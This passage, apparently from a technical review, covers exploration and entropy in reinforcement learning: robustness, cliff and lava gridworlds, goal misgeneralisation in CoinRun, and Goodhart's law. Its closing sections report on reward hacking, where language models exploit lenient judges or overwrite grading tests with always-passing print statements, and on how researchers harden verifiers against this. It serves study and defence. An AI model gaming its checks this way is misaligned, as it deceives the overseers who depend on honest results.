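A designer could instead train an ordinary policy and add random noise to its actions. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on an agent that had to cross a flat area from the top left to the bottom right, with large penalties for entering certain regions. The maximum-entropy policy was precise near those regions and became more random in the second half of the journey. When they added an L-shaped obstacle, this policy often found a way around it, while the standard policy always hit it. Adding noise to the standard policy's actions could get it past the obstacle, but also made it stray into the penalised regions.

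A maximum-entropy agent acts less randomly when a mistake would lose more reward. Suppose that in one state two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, and in another they are worth 10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the inferior action 48 per cent of the time in the first state and about once in 22,000 visits in the second. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes the inferior action 5 per cent of the time in both states. The maximum-entropy agent also trains with its own randomness, so it learns how to continue after an unusual move. Adding noise only after training can take an agent to states it never learned to handle.

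Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues found in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that the agent tends to keep its distance from hazards, where few safe actions remain, because its objective also rewards future entropy.

### When entropy leads to the wrong choice

The preference for states with many options is harmful when success requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with an agent that first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In both states, its next action is a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

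The best plan is to enter the good state and act precisely, which gives 2 more reward than entering the bad state. But limiting the agent's actions to a tenth of the range reduces its policy's entropy by $\ln 10 = 2.30$. At a temperature of 1, this entropy loss exceeds the reward gain, so the optimal maximum-entropy policy enters the bad state about 58 per cent of the time. SAC, whose policy in this test was a bell curve over actions, centred its first choice on the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one.

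The agent has correctly optimised the objective it was given, so more training would not help. Lowering the temperature below about 0.86 would help, because the entropy of the bad state would no longer outweigh the lost reward. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the problem can occur in any MDP with continuous actions. Inserting suitable extra states after a chosen state can make the maximum-entropy agent adopt any policy at that state, including the worst one, without changing the policy that earns the most reward.

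Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with a simplified flight model but always failed with a more realistic one, while PPO could succeed with the realistic model. They attribute SAC's failure to states in which only a narrow range of actions keeps the drone under control.

### Spreading visits over states

Policy entropy can also be an inefficient way to keep several routes in use. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and two separate routes divide at the first step. Choosing between them with a fair coin adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the policy entropy at that step, an average of only 0.007 per step over the episode. The agent can gain much more policy entropy by varying its movements slightly throughout a single route. However, the coin toss adds the full 0.69 to the state entropy, because it spreads the agent's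 visits over twice as many states.

Ashlag and colleagues therefore studied an objective that rewards state entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(d^\pi), \qquad H(d^\pi) = -\sum_s d^\pi(s)\ln d^\pi(s)$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. They proved that this objective also solves a robust problem over rewards. The adversary now uses information about where the agent goes overall, not only how it acts in each state, so the guarantee covers concentrated damage to the places the agent visits most.

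To test this, they trained agents on an empty eight-by-eight grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, and then changed the grid in three ways. For each method, they used the largest entropy weight that reduced performance on the original grid by less than 5 per cent. The agents trained with state entropy also used some policy entropy to keep training stable.

| Change to the grid | Best method | Other results |
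|---|---|---|
| A long wall | State entropy, by a clear margin | Policy entropy did much less well |
| Seven scattered blocks | Policy entropy, by a small margin | State entropy was close behind, and agents with neither did poorly |
| A goal in a random place | State entropy | Policy entropy also helped, but less |

These results are averages over 25 training runs, with 200 test episodes for each policy. They fit the idea that small random movements are enough to get around a single block, but that a long wall requires a substantially different route.

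Ashlag and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the puck and the barrier. Agents with state entropy often got around the barrier, while those with policy entropy did much worse than in Eysenbach and Levine's version. The worse result could be due to differences in setup, since Ashlag and colleagues used PPO instead of SAC, placed the barrier elsewhere, and limited the entropy weight by its effect on normal performance. Policy entropy can evidently preserve several routes in some settings, but designers cannot rely on it to do so.

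Since the agents with state entropy had policy entropy as well, either could have caused the improvement. To separate them, the experimenters continued training an already trained policy for two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it remained about as robust as before. This suggests that the protection came from visiting a wider spread of states, although training without policy entropy from the start was unstable.

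### Why state entropy needs many rollouts

The agent has to estimate its state entropy from rollouts, which are complete runs of its policy. The usual method measures the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours in the data. According to Ashlag and colleagues, the error of this estimate shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$ for $n$ rollouts and $D$ state features, while the error in the estimated return shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With six features, halving the entropy error takes 64 times as many rollouts, compared with four times as many for the return.

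Too few rollouts can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If the agent estimates its state entropy from a single rollout, it can score highly by following one long path through as many states as possible. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this on a two-by-six grid, where the path with the highest estimated entropy visits as many squares as possible before reaching the goal. That policy is deterministic and takes an unnecessarily long route, although the designer wanted varied and efficient behaviour.

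In the puck experiment, agents that used only a few rollouts per estimate could be less robust than agents with policy entropy alone. Estimation error may not be the main reason, because the estimated entropy covered only the puck's two coordinates, and with two features both errors shrink at the same rate. The number of rollouts hardly affected performance on the clear table, so a designer who tested only there would miss the problem.

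Increasing the weight on state entropy made the agents more robust at first, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

### What no entropy bonus can guarantee

Ashlag and colleagues proved that no regulariser based only on the policy and the original dynamics can reproduce the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. If every state and action gives the same reward, the agent's return is the same under any dynamics, so such a regulariser would have to be zero. Because it does not depend on the reward, it would then be zero for every policy in every environment and have no effect.

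A correct adjustment must depend on the rewards, because a change in dynamics is harmful only if it leads to states with lower rewards. A road closure does not slow the courier down if the detour is equally fast. The theorem allows useful lower bounds, such as the one based on the pessimistic reward. Ashlag and colleagues prove another for state entropy and show that adding policy entropy weakens this bound. They don't take this as proof that policy entropy is harmful, since it often helped in their experiments.

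Entropy can also make an agent's bad outcomes much worse. Conditional value at risk, a common measure of risk, is the average return in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1 per cent. For any temperature and any amount, however large, Ashlag and colleagues construct an MDP in which entropy regularisation lowers this average by that amount.

In their construction, an agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same expected return. For example, suppose the safe action always gives a reward of 10, while the gamble loses 1,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise gives about 20.2, for an expected return of 9.99. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe action and always receives 10. An agent that also maximises policy entropy, with a temperature of 1, chooses the gamble almost half the time. It therefore loses 1,000 about 0.5 per cent of the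 time, which brings the average of its worst 1 per cent of outcomes down to about −492. Increasing the possible loss, and raising the gamble's usual reward to keep the expected return the same, lowers this average without limit.

The entropy bonus depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is, not on how much the resulting rewards vary. The logarithm in the pessimistic reward does penalise low rewards, but designers who add an entropy bonus to an ordinary reward leave out the logarithm.

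### Noise in what the agent observes

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested noisy observations, whereas the disturbances so far affect rewards or dynamics. They used two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system (three equations that began as a simplified model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes irregular waves). They trained ten PPO controllers at each of five entropy levels, including zero, with clean observations. They then added random noise to the observations and measured the percentage increase in each controller's cost.

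Moderate entropy made the controllers more robust in both systems. Robustness kept improving as the entropy weight increased in the Lorenz system, but in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system it peaked at an intermediate weight and then declined, most clearly at the highest weight.

The entropy bonus had faded to zero after the first quarter of training, and the agents maximised performance alone for the rest. Any lasting benefit must therefore have come from how the early randomness shaped the network.

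Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for signs of this in the network's weights. They multiplied the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, which gives an upper limit on how sharply the network's most likely action can change when its input changes slightly. In the Lorenz system, this product tended to fall as the entropy weight rose. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it fell and then rose at the highest weight, matching the pattern in robustness. Lower sensitivity to noise in the observations could explain the results, but the experiment did not vary sensitivity separately from entropy.

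## Caution learned from exploratory mistakes

An agent can also learn from its own random moves to keep away from danger, if it accounts for those moves when it judges a route. Sutton and Barto's cliff example shows this on a grid 12 squares wide and four high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and a cliff fills the ten squares between them. Each step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

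The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17. Suppose the agent explores epsilon-greedily with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In any square next to the cliff, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off, because it moves at random 10 per cent of the time and one of the four possible moves leads off the cliff. The edge route has 11 such squares, counting the start, so the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or about 24 per cent per trip. On the top route, only the start is next to the cliff. As long as the agent explores, the edge route saves four steps but loses at least 24 points per trip to falls.

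### Two ways to value the next move

Two common learning rules choose differently between these routes. Both estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each square, and both correct the estimate after every step. Q-learning uses the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

and SARSA uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

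Here $s'$ is the next state, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount. Q-learning values the next square by its best action, whether or not the agent takes it. SARSA values it by the action $a'$ that the agent takes next, even if that action is random. SARSA is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, while Q-learning is called off-policy.

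Suppose the agent steps into an edge square where the best action is worth −6 and stepping off the cliff is worth −113 (the fall plus a new 13-step trip). Q-learning always moves its estimate of the step's value towards $-1 - 6 = -7$. SARSA usually does the same, but on 2.5 per cent of visits the next move is over the edge, and it moves its estimate towards −114. Ignoring other random moves, SARSA's estimate settles near −9.7. These reductions add up along the edge until SARSA values the route farther from the cliff more highly.

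With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning finds the shorter route but collects less reward during training than SARSA because it keeps falling. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same two routes at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes a three-state environment in which the best action depends on how much the agent explores. One of two actions leads to a state where a mistake loses a lot of reward. That action is worth 75.8 to an agent that never explores, compared with 74.9 for the alternative. If the agent explores half the time, the action is worth 58.6 and the alternative is worth 58.8.

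An off-policy method can also learn to avoid the cliff. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) tested one called G-learning, which first estimates values for a very random policy, then makes that policy less random as it collects data. G-learning avoided the cliff even better than a version of SARSA. Whether an agent learns this caution depends on whether its estimates allow for mistakes, which need not be the ones it is currently making.

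### When exploration stops or wind begins

If the designer freezes both policies after training and turns off exploration, the Q-learning agent reaches the goal in 13 steps without falling, while the SARSA agent still takes 17.

SARSA becomes less cautious if exploration fades while the agent is still learning. The edge route has ten more squares next to the cliff than the far route, which add about $10 \times (\varepsilon/4) \times 100 = 250\varepsilon$ to the expected loss per trip. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.6 per cent, this added loss is smaller than the four steps saved. Singh and colleagues proved that if the agent tries every action infinitely often and its rate of random moves gradually falls to zero, SARSA converges to the policy that is optimal for an agent that makes no errors, which on the cliff is the edge route.

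Now suppose we freeze the policies, turn exploration off, and add wind that replaces 10 per cent of the agent's moves with random ones. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) proves that a policy has the same value whether the environment makes these random replacements or the policy makes them itself. The SARSA agent has therefore already trained for this wind. It falls on about 3 per cent of attempts, almost always at the start, while the Q-learning agent falls on about 24 per cent.

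The protection depends on the wind resembling the agent's own errors. A gust that carried the agent three squares towards the cliff would knock it off either route. The 2018 method lets a designer plan for a particular level of disturbance, because it separates the random moves the policy must tolerate from those the agent makes to learn. In the method's cliff experiment, a narrow passage joined the two sides of the grid, and exploring 10 per cent of the time worked badly, so the experimenters raised the exploration rate.

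### The lava world

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a well-known early test of how agents cope when a hazard moves. An agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on a single layout and is then tested with the bridge one square higher or lower. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

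Two agents, Rainbow and A2C, each trained for a million steps. Rainbow extends DQN and learns off-policy, while A2C adjusts its policy directly and learns on-policy. In the shifted layouts, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

On-policy learning evidently did not protect A2C in this test. Its entropy bonus faded to zero or nearly zero over the first half of training, so the agent may have lost any caution it had learned from its own random actions. Caution also addresses only part of the problem. Because the lava never moved in training, an agent could succeed by memorising a path without learning to avoid lava. The shifted layouts are what Weltevrede and colleagues later called unreachable, meaning the agent could not have encountered them in training however much it explored.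 Continued learning is not a dependable remedy either, since many agents in the 2024 comparison of exploration methods never recovered after harmless lava became deadly.

Another of Leike and colleagues' grids tests the update rule better. It contains a flask of whisky and a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky earns 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9, so the agent moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update drank the whisky, because Q-learning values the position after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. With a SARSA update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

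An agent can also come to depend on its exploratory moves. In a third grid, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to push against a wall until a random move sent it left or right, which made it hard to predict. This worked reasonably well until its exploration rate fell close to 0.01 and its behaviour became almost deterministic.

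### Temperature as a safety margin

Leike and colleagues suggested entropy-regularised control as one remedy for the lava world. Massiani and colleagues have since studied how an entropy bonus works near safety constraints, which are limits the agent must never cross. If only $n(s)$ actions in state $s$ allow the agent to stay safe indefinitely, a safe policy can have an entropy there of at most

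$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) \leq \ln n(s)$$

On a grid, the entropy of an agent's safe moves is at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in open ground, where all four moves are safe, and $\ln 3 = 1.10$ next to a cliff, where only three are. The agent therefore loses up to 0.29 of entropy bonus with each step beside the cliff at a temperature of 1, and up to 1.44 at a temperature of 5. Squares that lead towards the edge also become less attractive, because the agent would have fewer safe moves later. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

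Eysenbach and Levine's guarantees hold only if the agent keeps sampling its actions. Here, much of the protection comes from the route the agent has learned, so it remains when the agent always takes its most likely action, as deployed agents often do.

A designer usually cannot tell the agent in advance which actions are unsafe, but can penalise failure. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty brings the learned policy as close as desired to the one that respects the constraints. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action is always safe. The required penalty grows with the temperature. If two moves are equally good except that one incurs a penalty of 100, an agent at a temperature of 10 chooses the penalised move about once for every 22,000 safe choices. At a temperature of 50, it chooses the penalised move about once for every seven safe choices.

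To test whether the extra distance helps, they trained SAC agents without noise and then added random disturbances to the agents' actions. In one task, agents balanced a pendulum and received more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle the motor was too weak to hold. They were penalised if it fell past 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum nearer to upright and withstood much stronger disturbances. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some training runs produced an agent that stood still.

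The noise in these tests starts only after training, like the wind on the cliff. Massiani and colleagues proved that raising the temperature makes the best safe policy keep more entropy over the long run, but their evidence that this protects the agent against noise is experimental. Designers commonly lower the temperature during training, and the paper advises against this if they want robustness. But keeping the temperature high can stop an agent from finishing a task whose only route is risky, much as entropy misled SAC in Zhang and colleagues' drone example.

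### The damage done while learning

SARSA learns to avoid the cliff by falling off it. The example returns the agent to the start after every fall, but a real robot may be destroyed by the first one. Leike and colleagues counted such mistakes in an island environment where a robot must reach a goal without touching water. They gave two agents their distance from the water at every step. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times during learning because neither algorithm could use this information.

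Epsilon-greedy exploration cannot rule out such accidents, because any random move could cause one. Designers can instead start the agent from human demonstrations, build the safety limit into the optimisation, or add a fail-safe policy that takes over when the agent is about to cross the limit. For all three methods, designers must have some knowledge of the danger in advance.

### When pessimism prevents learning

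An agent could also protect itself by assuming the worst about anything it has not tried. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives an example where this is sensible. The agent can repeat a safe action forever for a small reward, or take a risky action that leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one, and it does not know which.

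Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the safe action earns 0.3 per step, for a total of 3. The risky action has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a good state, which earns 1 per step, and a 40 per cent chance of leading to a bad state, which loses 0.5 per step. The risky action is then worth either 9 or −4.5, with an average of 3.6. An agent that maximises the average therefore takes the risky action and has a 40 per cent chance of being stuck with the loss, while a pessimistic agent takes the safe action.

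If the agent could leave the bad state after one step, trying the risky action would be worth about 6.2 on average. A pessimistic agent would still refuse, because it would compare the bad case, now worth about 2, with the 3 it gets from staying safe. The safe action reveals nothing about the risky one, so the agent would never try it. The cautious controllers in adaptive control had the same problem, and so does an agent that gathers its own data while planning for the worst case in a fixed robust set.

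Song and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent pessimistic early and more optimistic later. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what each action might lead to. When it plans, it values the action's future at a chosen quantile of that distribution instead of at the average. A quantile level $\kappa$ of 0.1 means that the agent thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the true value is lower. With enough data, the choice of quantile shifts the estimated value of the next state by about

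$$z_\kappa \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

where $z_\kappa$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the spread of the next state's value and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. With a spread of 10 and 25 trials, a level of 0.1 lowers the estimate by about 2.6 and a level of 0.9 raises it by the same amount. After 2,500 trials, the shift is only 0.26 either way. High levels thus work like the bonus in the upper-confidence-bound rule, and low levels work like a penalty for unfamiliar actions.

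The agent replans at random intervals. At the $k$th plan, it sets the level for each action to

$$\kappa_k(s,a) = \max\left\{1 - \delta\,\frac{N_k(s,a)}{\bar N_k}\,\frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt{k}},\; \kappa_{\min}\right\}$$

where $\bar N_k$ is the average number of trials per action (untried actions count as tried once), $\delta$ sets the strength of the early caution and $\kappa_{\min}$ is the most pessimistic level allowed. Take $\delta = 1$ and $\kappa_{\min} = 0.2$. An action with an average number of trials has a level of 0.2 at the 10th plan, 0.47 at the 100th and 0.76 at the 1,000th. An action tried a tenth as often already has a level of 0.95 at the 100th, so the agent becomes optimistic soonest about what it has neglected.

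Song and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, on the agent's regret averaged over the environments it initially considers possible. A larger $\delta$ makes the agent more cautious early on but raises this bound.

The experiments compared the adaptive agent with agents that kept a fixed level of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and with a form of Thompson sampling that draws one plausible environment and plans for it. In RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward at the start and a large one at the far end, the agent has to persist to find the large reward. The agent with a level of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned little more than the tiny reward in the six-state version, as did all three fixed-level agents in the ten-state version. The adaptive agent reached the far end and had lower regret than Thompson sampling in both versions.

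The other test was a slippery grid with a shortcut that dropped the agent into a hole 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling did worse than the adaptive method here too, because it sometimes sampled an environment in which the shortcut looked safe when it still had little data on it. Some pessimism helped the fixed-level agents. A level of 0.3 generally gave lower regret than 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3.

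An agent in one of these holes gets out after five steps on average, so its mistakes set it back only temporarily. Song and colleagues also distinguish their problem from safe exploration. The risk they address comes from poor estimates and shrinks as the agent gathers data, whereas a cliff stays just as dangerous however much the agent learns. An agent that grows more optimistic about neglected actions becomes more likely to try them, including any it could never recover from.

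## Exploration when the reward is wrong

An agent can explore its environment thoroughly and still learn to do the wrong thing competently. If an unintended goal earned the same reward as the intended one in training, the agent may keep pursuing it when the two goals require different actions, as the courier would if she had learned to turn at the red van. The reward may also be faulty from the start, so that the agent can score well while doing something its designers do not want.

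### When the coin moves

CoinRun is a Procgen platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which provides the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

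The failure can be hard to see in the agent's score, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun*, and it collected the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels. A policy that always moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

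To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The part of PPO that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on those estimates. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

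Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents went for coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the last fifth of each level. Agents needed more variation in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

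### Goals that the training levels never separate

In the original CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are the same event. An agent that explores these levels more will learn more about monsters and dead ends, but everything it sees will fit both goals equally well. Exploration could break the misleading link with background colour in Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped grid, but it can't separate the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun, because none of the agent's actions move the coin.

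*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can stop favouring the intended goal over a proxy (a substitute that usually calls for the same behaviour) when too few training levels separate the two. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels separates the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1 per cent and training ends within 0.01 of the optimum, the resulting policy may pursue either goal. To learn the intended goal in the paper's experiments with randomly sampled mazes, agents needed about 1 per cent of levels to separate the goals in one environment and about 10 per cent in two others.

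Researchers have also tested a kind of exploration that searches over levels instead of actions. An algorithm estimates the agent's regret on each level and trains it more often where the regret is high. If the agent goes to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it soon trains on more of them. In that maze, every version of the method worked when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner, while random sampling required about 10 per cent. When there were no such levels, the method could succeed only if the algorithm could create some by editing levels. The method also requires a reward that is correct in these unusual levels and a good estimate of the best achievable return. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than random sampling.

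An agent that explores after deployment may meet levels where the two goals require different behaviour. If it still receives the true reward there, it can learn which goal is right; otherwise it can discover only that the goals differ. Armstrong and colleagues' agent explored 50 new levels for 50 steps each, with no reward. Their company's proprietary method then proposed two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the first by comparing two images. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 72 per cent of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65 per cent.

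Later correction may not remove the old goal entirely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most were trained on one object and then on another. In new mazes, the agents trained in two stages still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them.

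### Why optimising a proxy first helps and then harms

In CoinRun the reward was correct, so the agent's failure showed up as lost reward once the coin moved. When the reward is a flawed proxy, the agent's score can keep rising while its real performance falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the pattern geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

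$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a), \qquad J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. In a finite MDP, the possible points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function defines a direction in this space, and a policy's return $J_R$ measures how far its point lies in that direction.

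A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect of the faces. An employer pays a courier 2 for each parcel she delivers and 1 for each kilometre she drives, although each kilometre costs the employer 1. There are ten parcels, and she can drive at most 20 kilometres. If she can vary parcels and kilometres freely, the steepest way to increase her pay is to add two parcels for every kilometre. After ten parcels and five kilometres, her pay is 25 and her real value to the employer is $20 - 5 = 15$. No parcels are left, so she can raise her pay only by driving further. At 20 kilometres, her pay is 40 and her real value is zero.

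The limit on parcels is one of the flat faces. Inside the solid, the agent can move directly towards higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the directions in which the two rewards increase are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns it further from the direction of the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

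Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated MDPs, using random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

### Stopping early and continuing to explore

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$. If the policy's point is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, some reward in that range starts to fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. The designer should therefore stop as soon as

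$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the space of possible policies. In the courier example, the angle is 53 degrees and the threshold is 1.79. Her pay rises by 2.24 per unit of distance while she has parcels left and by 1 afterwards, so the rule stops her at ten parcels and five kilometres.

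The rule would stop her there even if the pay scheme were exactly right, leaving her with pay of 25 when 40 was possible. It prevented every decline in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a trustworthy bound on the angle. Readers of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the paper, objected that real proxies often look accurate in familiar conditions and then fail completely in new ones. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that their measure counts all states and actions equally, so two rewards that agree only on familiar behaviour can be far apart. The theory is therefore consistent with the snake farms, but the angle is hard for designers to estimate.

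Continuing to explore can have a similar effect to stopping early or the opposite effect, depending on what exploration means. Karwowski and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation partly by changing the size of an entropy bonus, so a permanent bonus of the right size would have had the same effect as stopping early. The randomness would help by limiting how far the agent pursues the proxy, but the agent would learn nothing about the true reward. The worst-case guarantees for random policies likewise cover only altered rewards within a bounded set.

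Exploration that gathers information works against early stopping, because the agent's only feedback is the proxy reward. The courier, for example, has to try an unnecessary detour before she can learn that detours increase that reward.

### How exploration finds loopholes

Reward hacking means collecting reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. Recent evidence of it comes largely from language models. In a common form of training, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a verifier (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The model explores by sampling varied responses, and training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced it.

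Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, turned this into a prediction. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure, the number of times per training step that the starting model would be rewarded for it:

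$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the probability that the model writes the pattern and $f$ is the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model writes 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 6.

Hacking took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs. The time before hacking took hold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a model that tried a pattern twice as often would begin exploiting it in about half the time. All the hacking occurred on hard problems, where a hack was often the only response in its group to earn a reward.

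The model had to be taught these patterns first. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses contained one, and three control runs without the lessons showed no hacking in 300 steps. In this case, limited exploration kept the model from exploiting its judge's flaws.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found a similar effect of sampling in 325 training runs on programming problems, where increasing the number of responses per prompt could make hacking dominant sooner. If a model hacks once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 contains a hack 1.6 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2 per cent of the time. But some models that hacked more at the start took longer before half their responses were hacks, and the order of the problems also made a large difference.

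A model may return to reward hacking after its early attempts fail. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models could overwrite the tests that graded their code. They tried this and failed for about ten steps, then went back to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon became the dominant behaviour. A designer who looked only at step 20 would have seen hacking in decline. Models can also discover hacks after training, while they are being tested. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several games before finding a hack, and after using it once they were much more likely to hack again.

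Reward hacking learned on one task can also carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment with a known loophole and then measured hacking on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One model's hacking rate rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after it. Another's rose from 3 to 17 per cent during the reinforcement learning stage alone. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that hacking learned in a company's production training environments generalised into broader misalignment.

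### Finding flaws while designers can still fix them

When an agent finds a loophole in training, designers can close it before deployment. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained with the verifier as its reward learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) makes the process systematic. It uses agents' successful exploits to repair the verifier, then tests the repairs against stronger agents.

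Designers can also search for flaws in the reward without training a model on them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes probing the verifier directly with generated inputs before training starts. Exploration is still useful here as a way to test the reward.

Closing one loophole may lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, hacking with a different pattern began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The choice of repair also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and the trained models' true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

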